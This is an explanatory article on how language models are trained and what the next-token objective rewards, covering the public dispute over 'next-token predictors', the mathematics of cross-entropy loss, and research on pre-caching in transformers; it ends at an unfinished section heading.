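# Training objectives and what language models learn: next-token prediction, fine-tuning and human feedback

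## How language models are trained and what is disputed

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have such a model at their core. Developers choose a training objective, a quantity such as the model's average error, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model to lower that quantity (or raise it, for some objectives). Nobody writes the rules for calculating the probabilities by hand. The first objective is to give a high probability to the piece of text that actually came next in existing text. Developers later train the model on example answers, human preferences, and tasks whose answers a program can check.

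There are two disputes about this training process. One is whether learning to predict human writing can teach a model anything deeper than how to imitate it. The other is whether the later training adds knowledge and ability or mostly changes how the model presents what it already has.

### Tokens, weights, loss and gradient descent

A model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers.

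The model's weights determine what happens to those numbers. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a language model as a neural network, made up of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on every connection between them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The dominant design, the transformer, also has a mechanism called attention, which lets the numbers for one token draw on the numbers for others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it".

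Training starts from weights that produce useless predictions. Suppose the model receives "To be or not to" and gives the token "be" a probability of 2%. The text does continue with "be", so a loss function, usually cross-entropy, turns that 2% into a penalty called the loss, which is large for a low probability and close to zero for a probability near 100%. Gradient descent then reduces the loss. For every weight in the network, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Given the same words again, the model might now put 2.1% on "be". Each step improves the predictions very little, so training takes an enormous number of them. The procedure adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss and never specifies what they should represent.

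Generating text requires a rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. The rule can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random, with a "temperature" setting that controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. The system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against confusing the probabilities a model has learned with the samples a particular rule produces. Lin argues that bland output usually reflects product choices, such as a low temperature or later training that favours generic phrasing, and doesn't show that the model has learned only an average of its training text.

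### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first stage, scores the probability the model gives to each actual next token in a very large body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and code. This produces a base model.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training, although Millière and Buckner note that the terms are misleading, since both phases are training. Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining, predicting each next token, but uses example answers that people have selected. The remaining stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model, which developers have trained on people's judgements of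 which answers are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the model's code against tests. Developers of the most advanced models also use post-training to teach them to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Millière and Buckner report that such models consistently do better than ordinary ones on reasoning tasks.

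All of these stages change the same weights. Lin objects to the common picture of fine-tuning and RLHF as a removable filter on top of a neutral core, citing DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, separate software interrupts answers on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But some of the censorship is in the weights, and outside groups had to fine-tune the model further or edit its weights to reduce it. Most of the model's measured ability remained.

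A finished product also includes components that don't come from training. According to Lin, GPT-4 answered questions about current facts 32.6 to 49.0% more accurately when the system around it first fetched relevant documents. The model's weights were the same in both cases. Researchers therefore have to exclude the effect of such help before they credit an ability to a training objective.

### Base model and assistant

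Most people have only used language models after post-training. In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper showed readers how a model behaves without it in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She installed the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". Instead of answering, the model continued her words as if they were the start of a sentence: "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". (Rutherford B. Hayes held the office in 1880, and no president resigned before 1974.) When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, the model continued that text too, with a muddled story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents. A current assistant given the same request attempted the poem she had asked for, though the result was clumsy.

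Piper's explanation is that, in the text a base model learns from, an answer does not usually follow a question. That seems right, but her example mixes two failings. GPT-2 continued the question when she wanted an answer, which is a matter of format, and Millière and Buckner say that base models in general cannot reliably follow instructions. GPT-2 also made up a resignation, which is a matter of how well it predicts. Piper admits that it is a very weak predictor, and it dates from 2019, a year before GPT-3, which Millière and Buckner count as the first widely recognised large language model. A fairer test of what a base model knows would give it a sentence that the right answer completes, such as "The president of the United States in 1880 was". The demonstration shows that post-training changes how a model responds to a question, but it can't show how much the model knew beforehand.

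### The public dispute

Piper was answering Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models "produce writing not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to come next. In his view, they "mimic and mirror" rather than think and feel. He concluded that they cannot understand anything.

Piper replies that this describes only the first step of training. Assistants have also learned to interpret instructions and to choose responses that their makers would approve of, and she credits almost all of their intelligent behaviour to the work done after pretraining. She adds that an assistant will produce very surprising text on request, which seems odd for a machine that could only supply the likeliest word. This point is weak, because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it, so a good predictor would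 supply it too. She also offers an example of what the systems can now do. While she worked on the article, Anthropic's Claude was modifying a video game for her, and when the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, read it and fixed the fault. This is good evidence of competence, but it doesn't show which stage of training the competence came from.

A reader made roughly that objection in a comment on the article. The commenter wrote that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that fine-tuning shifts the predictions but almost all the information is in the base model.

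Piper and the commenter disagree partly because "next-token predictor" has two senses. It can describe the interface, in which the model takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token. The commenter is right that no later stage of training changes this. The term can also describe the training objective, and Piper is right that reinforcement learning does not score a model on how closely its probabilities match existing text. The rest of their disagreement is about how much each stage of training contributes. Piper is discussing where intelligent behaviour comes from and the commenter where information is located, so both could be correct if post-training mainly turns stored information into useful behaviour. Neither offers a measurement, but experiments on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can supply some.

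Some sceptics don't rely on the prediction argument. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to writing, print and internet search, as ways of getting information that other people have accumulated. They think it is a mistake to view the models primarily as intelligent agents. That comparison could hold even if the models have complex internal mechanisms. Lin recalls that the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Piper never wants to hear again, originally stood for a broader critique that covered the scale of the models, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text, as well as the claim about form and meaning.

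### The redescription fallacy

The dispute centres on an inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference is that because developers pretrain language models to minimise next-token error, the models only predict tokens and therefore cannot have sophisticated capabilities such as reasoning. Millière and Buckner think it rests on two mistakes.

One mistake is to ignore post-training, which optimises a model for functions other than prediction. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) illustrate this in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* with two household products. Play-Doh was first sold as wallpaper cleaner, but after children played with it, the manufacturer reworked it with colours and moulds, so it is now a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company did not redesign the basic product for lubrication,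 so the three philosophers say it is still "just a water displacer". Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers later optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

This is a reasonable account of what an assistant is for, but it is less conclusive about what an assistant can do, because a final stage of training that changed only the model's tone would also count as optimising it for a new purpose. The argument also doesn't affect Harper's view of the base model.

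The other mistake, which also affects descriptions of the base model, is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the machine could also be described as only doing arithmetic. They think "next-token predictor" leaves out too much, as "number cruncher" does. For example, if one model is good on baseball and bad on baking, and another is the reverse, both predict tokens, so that description cannot explain the difference between them. Scott Alexander makes a related complaint about confusing levels of optimisation in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten.

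Exposing the fallacy removes an argument against reasoning or understanding in language models, but provides no evidence for either. It also does not make the objective irrelevant. Millière and Buckner grant that the training data and the objective plausibly constrain what a model can learn, and that mathematical results limit what a transformer can compute without changes to its design or to how it is run. A sceptic could therefore strengthen Harper's argument by showing that imitation is enough to score well, or that training in practice never produces more than imitation.

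### Three questions that the dispute runs together

The rebuilt argument would have to keep apart what the objective rewards, what a perfect solution would contain, and what training finds in practice.

Suppose the training text includes many lines of addition. The objective rewards a model for assigning high probability to the correct digits, however it arrives at them. If the sums can be long, no model of limited size could store them all, so a model that got every one right would have to contain something equivalent to a procedure for adding. The model that training actually produces might contain a table of common sums, a rough rule for how large the answer should be, a working procedure, or some mixture, and nobody can tell which from the objective alone.

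What a model learns can change during a single training run. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an effect known as grokking, in which a model apparently only memorises its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get unseen ones right. The model fits the training data both before and after this change.

Harper's argument goes directly from what the objective rewards to what the model contains. Enthusiasts also skip a step when they go from the true observation that perfect prediction would require deep knowledge of the world to the claim that existing models have that knowledge. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* rejects the idea that nobody really understands how language models work, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working one in 200 lines of code. But such a short program sets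 out the network's design and training procedure. Researchers still have to discover what the weights do after training.

A serious sceptical position on what language models learn from training has a simple and a stronger version. In the simple version, which Beckmann and Queloz set out before arguing against it, a model only records how often word sequences occur, such as how often "The best pet is a" precedes "dog" and how often "cat", and grasps nothing behind the counts. Millière and Buckner reply to the similar idea that a model is a giant lookup table. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that is absent from their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. The stronger version accepts that models can produce something new, but holds that they succeed by interpolation, on cases sufficiently like their training examples, and become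 unreliable beyond them. Its supporters point to tasks on which a superficial change of wording makes performance collapse. These results are relevant evidence, but each concerns particular models and may not hold for their successors.

### What "understanding" can mean here

The dispute about training objectives cannot be settled while each side means something different by "understanding". Beckmann and Queloz start from a view widely held among philosophers of knowledge, that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts connect, and that someone who does so can cope with new circumstances and work out what would have happened if things had been different. This view yields a testable definition, that a model understands something to the extent that it handles new cases that depend on the same underlying structure, and does so using internal states that reflect that structure.

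The two halves require different experiments. For the first, researchers test the model on cases that differ from its training data in controlled ways, because a high score on familiar material may come from memory or a superficial cue. For the second, they study the model's internal activations. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to tell whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. So researchers also erase the information and check whether the model still prefers the correct verb. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, the erasure directly impaired the model's subject-verb agreement, which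 is strong evidence that the model had been relying on that information.

The internal evidence also answers part of an objection from Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He argues that engineers build language models to produce the outward signs of intelligence, so it is circular to take those signs as proof of it. This is a good reason to distrust a fluent conversation. The objection is weaker against a test on cases that the training could not have covered, and weaker still against an intervention on the model's internal states, which nobody tuned to appear intelligent.

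This definition of understanding does not include consciousness. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have, and he ascribes only the former to current models. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell cautions that models which appear to understand language may not understand it as humans do. Her caution is compatible with this definition, since a model could pass both kinds of test by means very different from a human's. A model could also pass them for one task and fail them for another. Beckmann and Queloz find that memorised fragments, shallow rules of thumb and general procedures coexist in a single model, so they ask which of these the model uses on a given task.

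## What the next-token objective rewards

The penalty for each prediction in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 nats. At 0.5 it is 0.69 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.6 nats. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes add far more to the loss than hesitant ones.

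Training lowers the average of these penalties. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the average as

L(q) = −E[ (1/n) · Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here q is the model, x is a document of n tokens, the sum runs over those tokens, and E is the average over the documents the source of the training text could produce. The formula has no term for truth, style or usefulness, which affect the loss only where they help to predict the next token.

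### The lowest possible loss

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero on most text, because writers can continue it in more than one way. Suppose that after "The best pet is a", 60% of texts continue with "dog" and 40% with "cat". A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 nats. A model that puts 90% on "dog" and 10% on "cat" does worse, at 0.98 nats, because its loss is 2.3 nats whenever the next word is "cat". A model that splits the probability evenly has an average loss of 0.69 nats.

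This holds in general. Write p for the true probability of each possible next token in some context, and q for the model's probability. The expected loss is −Σ p ln q, and it splits into two parts:

expected loss = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows p exactly. It does not depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using q in place of p. The divergence equals −Σ p ln(q/p), and it is never negative. Since ln z is at most z − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when q = p for every token, so only the true distribution gives the lowest possible loss.

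The objective therefore rewards accurate probabilities across the whole vocabulary, including the unlikely tokens, so the common description of a language model as a machine for guessing the likeliest next word is slightly wrong. Probabilities are accurate here if they match the text, even when the text is factually wrong. If 30% of web pages get a date wrong, and nothing earlier on the page indicates whether it is one of them, the best prediction gives the wrong date a probability of 30%.

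Cao and Vempala show that the split also holds for whole documents, where the average loss multiplied by the document length equals the entropy of the documents plus the KL divergence between the real documents and the model's. Nobody knows the entropy of web text exactly, so a developer who measures a loss of 2 nats per token can't tell how much of it a better model could remove.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

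The next-token objective rewards matching the true distribution, however hard that distribution is to compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) uses this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to argue that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts. He is responding to the claim that a system trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the humans who wrote it. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and he thinks the difficulty of that task does not stop at the level of human intelligence.

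One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote the line "8633 = 89 × 97" could choose 89 and 97 and then multiply them. A forger who only wanted a similar line could pick any two primes and write, say, "4331 = 61 × 71". But a predictor given "8633 =" has to put a high probability on 89, which requires factoring 8633.

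Suppose that each number is one token, that the two primes are different and that the smaller comes first. The loss on "89" then depends on how far a model can narrow down the possibilities, if it spreads its probability evenly over whatever is left:

| What the model can work out | Candidates left | Loss on "89" |
|---|---|---|
| The factor has two digits | 90 | 4.5 nats |
| The factor is a two-digit prime | 21 | 3.0 nats |
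| Both primes are above 80, because the product is above 8000 | 2 (83 and 89) | 0.69 nats |
| The actual factors | 1 | 0 |

So the objective rewards factoring, but it also rewards the shortcut in the third row, which removes more than three quarters of the loss of a model that knows only the primes. Shortcuts help much less with very large numbers. The reward also depends on how common such lines are. If one token in a million is a factor of this kind, learning to factor lowers the average loss by about three millionths of a nat.

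The line is hard to predict because the product comes before its factors. If the page had "89 × 97 = 8633", the predictor would only have to multiply. A language model that generates the list itself has the same problem, since after producing "8633 =" it still has to find the factors.

Cao and Vempala prove a general version of this. They assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no efficient algorithm can factor the product of two large random primes more than about 1% of the time. A short program can still generate correct lines, each giving a product followed by its prime factors, by choosing the primes first and then multiplying them. An efficient model that generated these lines correctly from left to right could also complete a line from a given product. This would make it an efficient factoring algorithm, which contradicts the assumption. So once the numbers are large enough, an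 efficient next-token model fails on text that a short program produces easily.

Yudkowsky gives other examples. Some web pages list passwords or other strings after their hashes, which are codes that are easy to compute from a string and very hard to reverse. Scientific papers report results, and news stories report events that perhaps nobody was smart enough to foresee. People spend hours or days on a text that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Writers also make mistakes, and an observer can predict someone's mistakes without being prone to making them.

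His list groups together cases that differ in how much of the loss is entropy and how much is divergence. The factors of 8633 follow from the number, so the entropy is zero and a model with enough computation could remove all of the loss. Nothing earlier in a news story helps to predict the outcome of a coin toss, so every predictor has an expected loss of at least 0.69 nats there, however intelligent it is. Most news and most experimental results lie somewhere in between. The objective rewards a model for extracting everything the earlier text implies about what comes next, which can take great skill, but not for information the text doesn't contain.

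### Sutskever's claim about what lies behind the text

Yudkowsky attributes a more ambitious version of the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow".

Sutskever's own statements from March 2023 are close to this. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He said that people produce text because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that all of those could be deduced from next-token prediction. In a conversation with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, he said that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In a transcript of the same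 conversation, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he also says that the training amounts to "learning a world model".

His claim to Patel is about a model that already predicts well. The mathematics partly supports it, because a model near the minimum loss has to respond to everything in the context that affects the next token, and much of what affects it is the writer's situation. But this doesn't show that the model represents that situation in any form a person would recognise. His claim to Huang is about the networks that training actually produces, and the objective alone isn't enough to establish it.

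### Objections to Yudkowsky's comparison

Yudkowsky called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task of GPT models is harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that prediction isn't capped at the human level but thought this step of the argument was invalid. He pointed out that part of what human brains do is also to minimise errors in predicting sensory signals. Perfectly predicting the signals from a human retina would be about as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, because either could depend on almost anything in the world.

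In Kulveit's view, a task has no particular difficulty until someone sets a level of performance. If the levels are realistic, the two tasks can no longer be ranked by difficulty, since GPT-4 predicts web text better than people do but cannot do everything a typical person does. He thought it more useful to ask how each system uses its limited computation. A predictor with limited computation would gain little from modelling a person's random slips in detail, much as a person gains little from trying to predict lottery numbers.

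Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task", not to rank the two tasks in the abstract. He was addressing people who believe that imitation imposes a ceiling. In the discussion under the post, he also endorsed a commenter's reading that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. On this reading, the claim is hard to dispute but much weaker. It removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but gives no reason to think that text prediction in particular will produce great intelligence.

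A later reviewer of the post had a different objection, that its title and last line are about what GPT models *are* (predictors, and neither imitators nor simulators of characters), while the argument between them only concerns the task that developers train them on. This seems right, and the mistake is related to the redescription fallacy. Another commenter defended the post by saying it was really about the direction in which the loss pushes a model that has already reached human ability. On that view, the argument only requires that a predictor as good as a human still has a lot of avoidable loss.

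### How well people predict the next token

People are rather bad at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people play an online game with random passages from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. A player guessed the next token, saw the right answer and then guessed the one after it. Across 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% accuracy. GPT-3 got 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, was more accurate than every one of the players. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which takes roughly five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%.

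People don't naturally read in tokens, so some of the gap may be unfair to them. When the researchers counted only the 62% of tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because people struggle with word fragments or because the filter removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. They also checked whether the models had done well by memorizing training passages. On a related dataset, GPT-Neo-1.3B chose the right token 54.5% of the time on its training text and 54.7% on held-out text, so memorizing particular passages probably explains very little of the models' accuracy.

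Accuracy only counts whether the top guess is right, while the training loss depends on the probability given to the right token. No one can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment estimated people's loss indirectly. Fifty-four people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the real next token and one suggested by the smallest version of GPT-2. They said how likely each was by choosing one of eleven options between 1% and 99%. With enough of these comparisons, the researchers could estimate the probability people would have given the real token, and from that calculate people's loss.

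People did worse than the small GPT-2 here too, but this result is less certain because it is based on 120 passages, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people who know what comes next may still be bad at expressing it as a percentage. Shlegeris and colleagues claim only to have reasonable evidence that human loss is high.

The comparison gives Yudkowsky's distinction some empirical support. People write far more coherently than GPT-2, but GPT-2 predicts the next token better. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs probabilities for all the plausible ones, which requires using many features of the text that don't affect how well it reads.

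Calling a model "superhuman" at next-token prediction can be misleading. Small models had passed people at this task by 2022, but nobody thinks GPT-Neo-125M was more intelligent than the people it beat. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) add in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that a model can predict the next token well and still plan poorly, and that the comparison with people may partly reflect how much general knowledge a model can store.

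Later research on human reading supports the point about stored knowledge. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use language models' probabilities to explain reading times. Until about 2022, models that predicted text more accurately also matched human reading times more closely. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) report that this relationship has since reversed, because current models find many words much more predictable than human readers do.

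They blame two kinds of memory, long-term and short-term. In long-term memory, models hold facts that many readers never knew or have forgotten. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", for example, a model is likely to give a high probability to "Tupelo". An English-speaking child has met at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. In short-term memory, a transformer, unlike a person, can draw on the exact words from many pages back, so it can predict a repeated passage with a probability close to one.

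Oh and Linzen also trace part of the difference to the objective. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct word. If two models give "Tupelo" the same probability, they have the same loss on it, even if one puts the rest of its probability on "Memphis" and the other on "banana". People make vaguer predictions based on meaning, so a reader who doesn't know the answer still expects some city. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their memory hypothesis as observational and preliminary. If they are right, loss can fall well below the human level, as the defence of Yudkowsky requires, but models have achieved much of that reduction by remembering more than people do.

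### Low loss and successful imitation

Yudkowsky contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), used mostly for images. In a GAN, a generator produces examples and a second network, the distinguisher, tries to tell them from real ones. Yudkowsky says GPT models have a much harder task, because a GAN's generator only has to produce something that passes as real.

*Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) shows that the contrast between predicting data well and producing convincing imitations is weaker than it looks. But the paper also gives an example in which the two objectives favor different models. Suppose a model of human ages must treat every age from zero to some maximum as equally likely. Prediction loss is lowest with a maximum of 119, the age of the oldest living person when the paper was written, because any lower maximum would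 give that person's age a probability of zero. But about 17% of the ages this model generates are over 100, which makes its output easy to distinguish from real data. A lower maximum would make the output more convincing.

The conflict arises because the model is too rigid to fit the facts. For more flexible models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that the two objectives largely coincide. If some test can tell the model's output from real text, then changing the model to pass the test also lowers its prediction loss. For example, if "the" is rarer in the model's output than in real text, raising the probability of "the" makes the output more like real text and also lowers the loss.

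This is consistent with the factoring example because the difficulty of imitation depends on who chooses the start of the line. A generator that invents the whole line can start with the primes and avoid factoring. In the game that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use for their general proof, imitation is as hard as prediction because the generator has to supply the next token after a piece of real text. Given "8633 =", it has to find 89, or a distinguisher that can do arithmetic will detect the error.

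Cao and Vempala extend this from one token to a stretch of k tokens. Their distinguisher is a test that takes some real text and the k tokens after it, and outputs 0 or 1. It might output 1 if the k tokens contain an arithmetical error. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over positions in the text. A test that outputs 1 on 13% of the model's continuations and 3% of the real ones has an advantage of 0.1. The test is "bounded" because it must be a neural network below a fixed size and running time.

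The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks process text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest next-token loss within a given size limit. Under that assumption, for any k and any small number ε, a procedure that trains networks of slightly increasing size returns one against which no bounded distinguisher has an advantage above ε. With a probability of at least 90%, the procedure needs to try only two sizes. The necessary network size grows polynomially with k, the size of the distinguisher and 1/ε, but doesn't depend on document length.

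The proof begins with a model whose output some test can distinguish from real text with advantage α. One can repair the model by multiplying the probability of every continuation the test flags by e^(−α), which is about 0.9 when α is 0.1, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Cao and Vempala prove that some version of this repair, applied to successive blocks of k tokens, lowers the average loss by at least α²/(4k), which is 0.00025 nats per token when α = 0.1 and k = 10. They also prove that a slightly larger recurrent network can implement the repaired model.

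If the best network of the next size up improves the loss by less than ε²/4k over the best network of the current size, no bounded test can have an advantage above ε over the smaller network. If such a test existed, the repair would have produced a bigger improvement. Large improvements can't continue indefinitely, because the loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero. So if a starting size is picked at random from a long enough range, the next size up will usually improve the loss only a little. The argument doesn't require knowing what the test is or searching for one.

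Low prediction loss leads to good imitation because any regular difference between the model's text and real text can be used to lower the loss, if a small enough network can detect it. Cao and Vempala give the example of training text full of multi-step calculations that a small network can check. The best predictor of a large enough size would then generate calculations that are correct about as often as those in the training text.

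They also give a simpler inequality that holds for any architecture. If δ is the model's avoidable loss per token, no test on k tokens can have an advantage above √(kδ/2). With δ = 0.01 and k = 10, the limit is 0.22. At k = 100 it rises to 0.71, which guarantees very little, so a small error per token can still allow obvious faults over a long passage. δ is also hard to measure, because it depends on the unknown entropy of the text.

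The main theorem does not closely match how developers train language models. Developers use transformers and gradient descent, which may not find the lowest loss, and they train on a finite sample of text, whereas the theorem uses the true distribution. Cao and Vempala leave how much text is necessary to later work. Their bound also keeps the network small but allows its running time to grow exponentially with k. They think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, and they again use factoring as an example. A small network can check that 89 × 97 = 8633, and it can do the same for numbers with hundreds of digits, but no one knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. A network that reliably produced the factors might be small enough to satisfy the theorem and still take far too long to run.

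## How training on one token at a time builds representations that reach further

Models trained on ordinary text or on records of games often compute more than what helps them predict the very next token, even though the loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gave to it. Their activations can carry information about words several tokens ahead, or about parts of a game board that have no bearing on the next move. Bachmann and Nagarajan found an exception in artificial path-finding tasks, where models computed little beyond what helped with the next token.

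Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless for next-token prediction if an optimal predictor could do without it. A feature here is information that a weighted sum of the activations can recover. They ask how such features arise when the objective scores only next-token predictions. They answer that a prediction error at one position also changes what the model computes at other positions.

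### Three routes for the training signal

A transformer predicts the next token at every position in a text, and attention lets each position use the numbers computed at earlier positions. Training lowers the total loss across all positions.

Suppose a story begins "Maria hid the key under the mat." When the model reaches "mat", the next token is a full stop, and knowing where the key is doesn't help predict it. Training could still lead the model to record the key's location at that point, through pre-caching or circuit sharing.

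Direct learning comes from the loss on the full stop, which provides almost no training signal for recording the location. Pre-caching comes from the losses on later tokens. If the story goes on "She came home and lifted the", attention can draw on the numbers at the first "mat", so the loss on the second "mat" flows back through attention and adjusts the weights that produced those numbers. Circuit sharing happens because the model uses the same weights at every position. Weights that learn to compute an object's location in sentences where it helps predict the next token will compute it here too.

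Rofin and colleagues prove that these routes account for the whole gradient. To separate them, they recalculate the gradient while treating the representation at one position and layer as a fixed constant, so that no training signal can flow back through it. The resulting change in the gradient of the immediate next-token loss is the direct part, and the change in the gradients of the later losses is the pre-cached part. Whatever remains reaches the weights without passing through that representation, and is the shared part:

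∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

Researchers can also remove a route and see what the model fails to learn. To remove pre-caching, Rofin and colleagues use myopic training, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Later positions can still read what earlier positions have stored, but the gradient from their loss doesn't flow back to those earlier positions. The loss on the second "mat" can train the model to use what it stored at the first, but can't change what it stores there.

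To remove circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues choose a dividing point in the sequence and use one set of weights before it and another after it. The second set can still use what the first has stored. If they remove both routes at once, nothing after the dividing point influences the weights before it. They leave direct learning in place throughout because it is the main source of the signal for the next-token task.

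Wu and colleagues designed myopic training to test a rival explanation that they call breadcrumbs. On this hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones, so the model learns them without any training pressure to help with later tokens. If breadcrumbs were the full explanation, myopic training would barely reduce performance.

### What models lose without pre-caching

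Myopic training can fail almost completely on a task designed to need preparation. Wu and colleagues gave a two-layer transformer a sequence of random numbers. At most positions the correct output was the current number x, but occasionally it was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so the best strategy is to calculate each sine when its number arrives and store it. When the sum was required only 1% of the time, any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary model learned to store the sines anyway, and had a loss of 0.096. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

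Rofin and colleagues used two tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In one, Majority, ten random tokens are followed by ten copies of whichever token was most frequent among them (or a random mixture if there was a tie). The running majority doesn't help predict the first ten tokens, because they are random, but probes still recovered it from the activations at those positions. The probes did worst on models trained with neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing, and restoring either one improved the result. All the models still solved the task, because a single step of attention at the end is enough to count the tokens.

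In Conditioned Majority, the second half of the sequence repeats the token that most often came straight after "A" in the first half. This requires two steps, so the first layer can mark each token that follows an "A" and the second can collect the marked tokens. Ordinary models got the first answer right 99% of the time, and models without circuit sharing 100%. Without pre-caching, accuracy fell to 76%, whether or not the weights were shared. Circuit sharing can't make up the loss because the mark has little immediate use at any position, so training each position only for its own prediction wouldn't produce it.

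On ordinary text, the increase in loss from myopic training varies a lot between experiments. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2 on web passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a version given only the current token. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours breadcrumbs. In a further test, they gave a new model the ordinary model's stored states for all earlier positions and trained it only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little. But in a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, myopic training raised the loss more as model size increased.

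Rofin and colleagues found a far bigger effect in much smaller models, which they trained on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 3.29 without pre-caching and 2.53 with it, so the myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability. Probes could identify simple syntax, namely parts of speech and grammatical relations, about equally well in both kinds of model. Pre-caching mattered more, at least in the middle layers, for a feature that tracked an excerpt's position in the original story.

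The smaller models lost more, which is surprising because Wu and colleagues saw the penalty rise with size. The two experiments used different text and amounts of training, and either could explain the discrepancy. Myopic training may also be harder to do. When Rofin and colleagues tried it on a board game, training was much less stable, so part of the higher loss on TinyStories could come from poor optimisation rather than the missing preparation.

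### The board inside Othello-GPT

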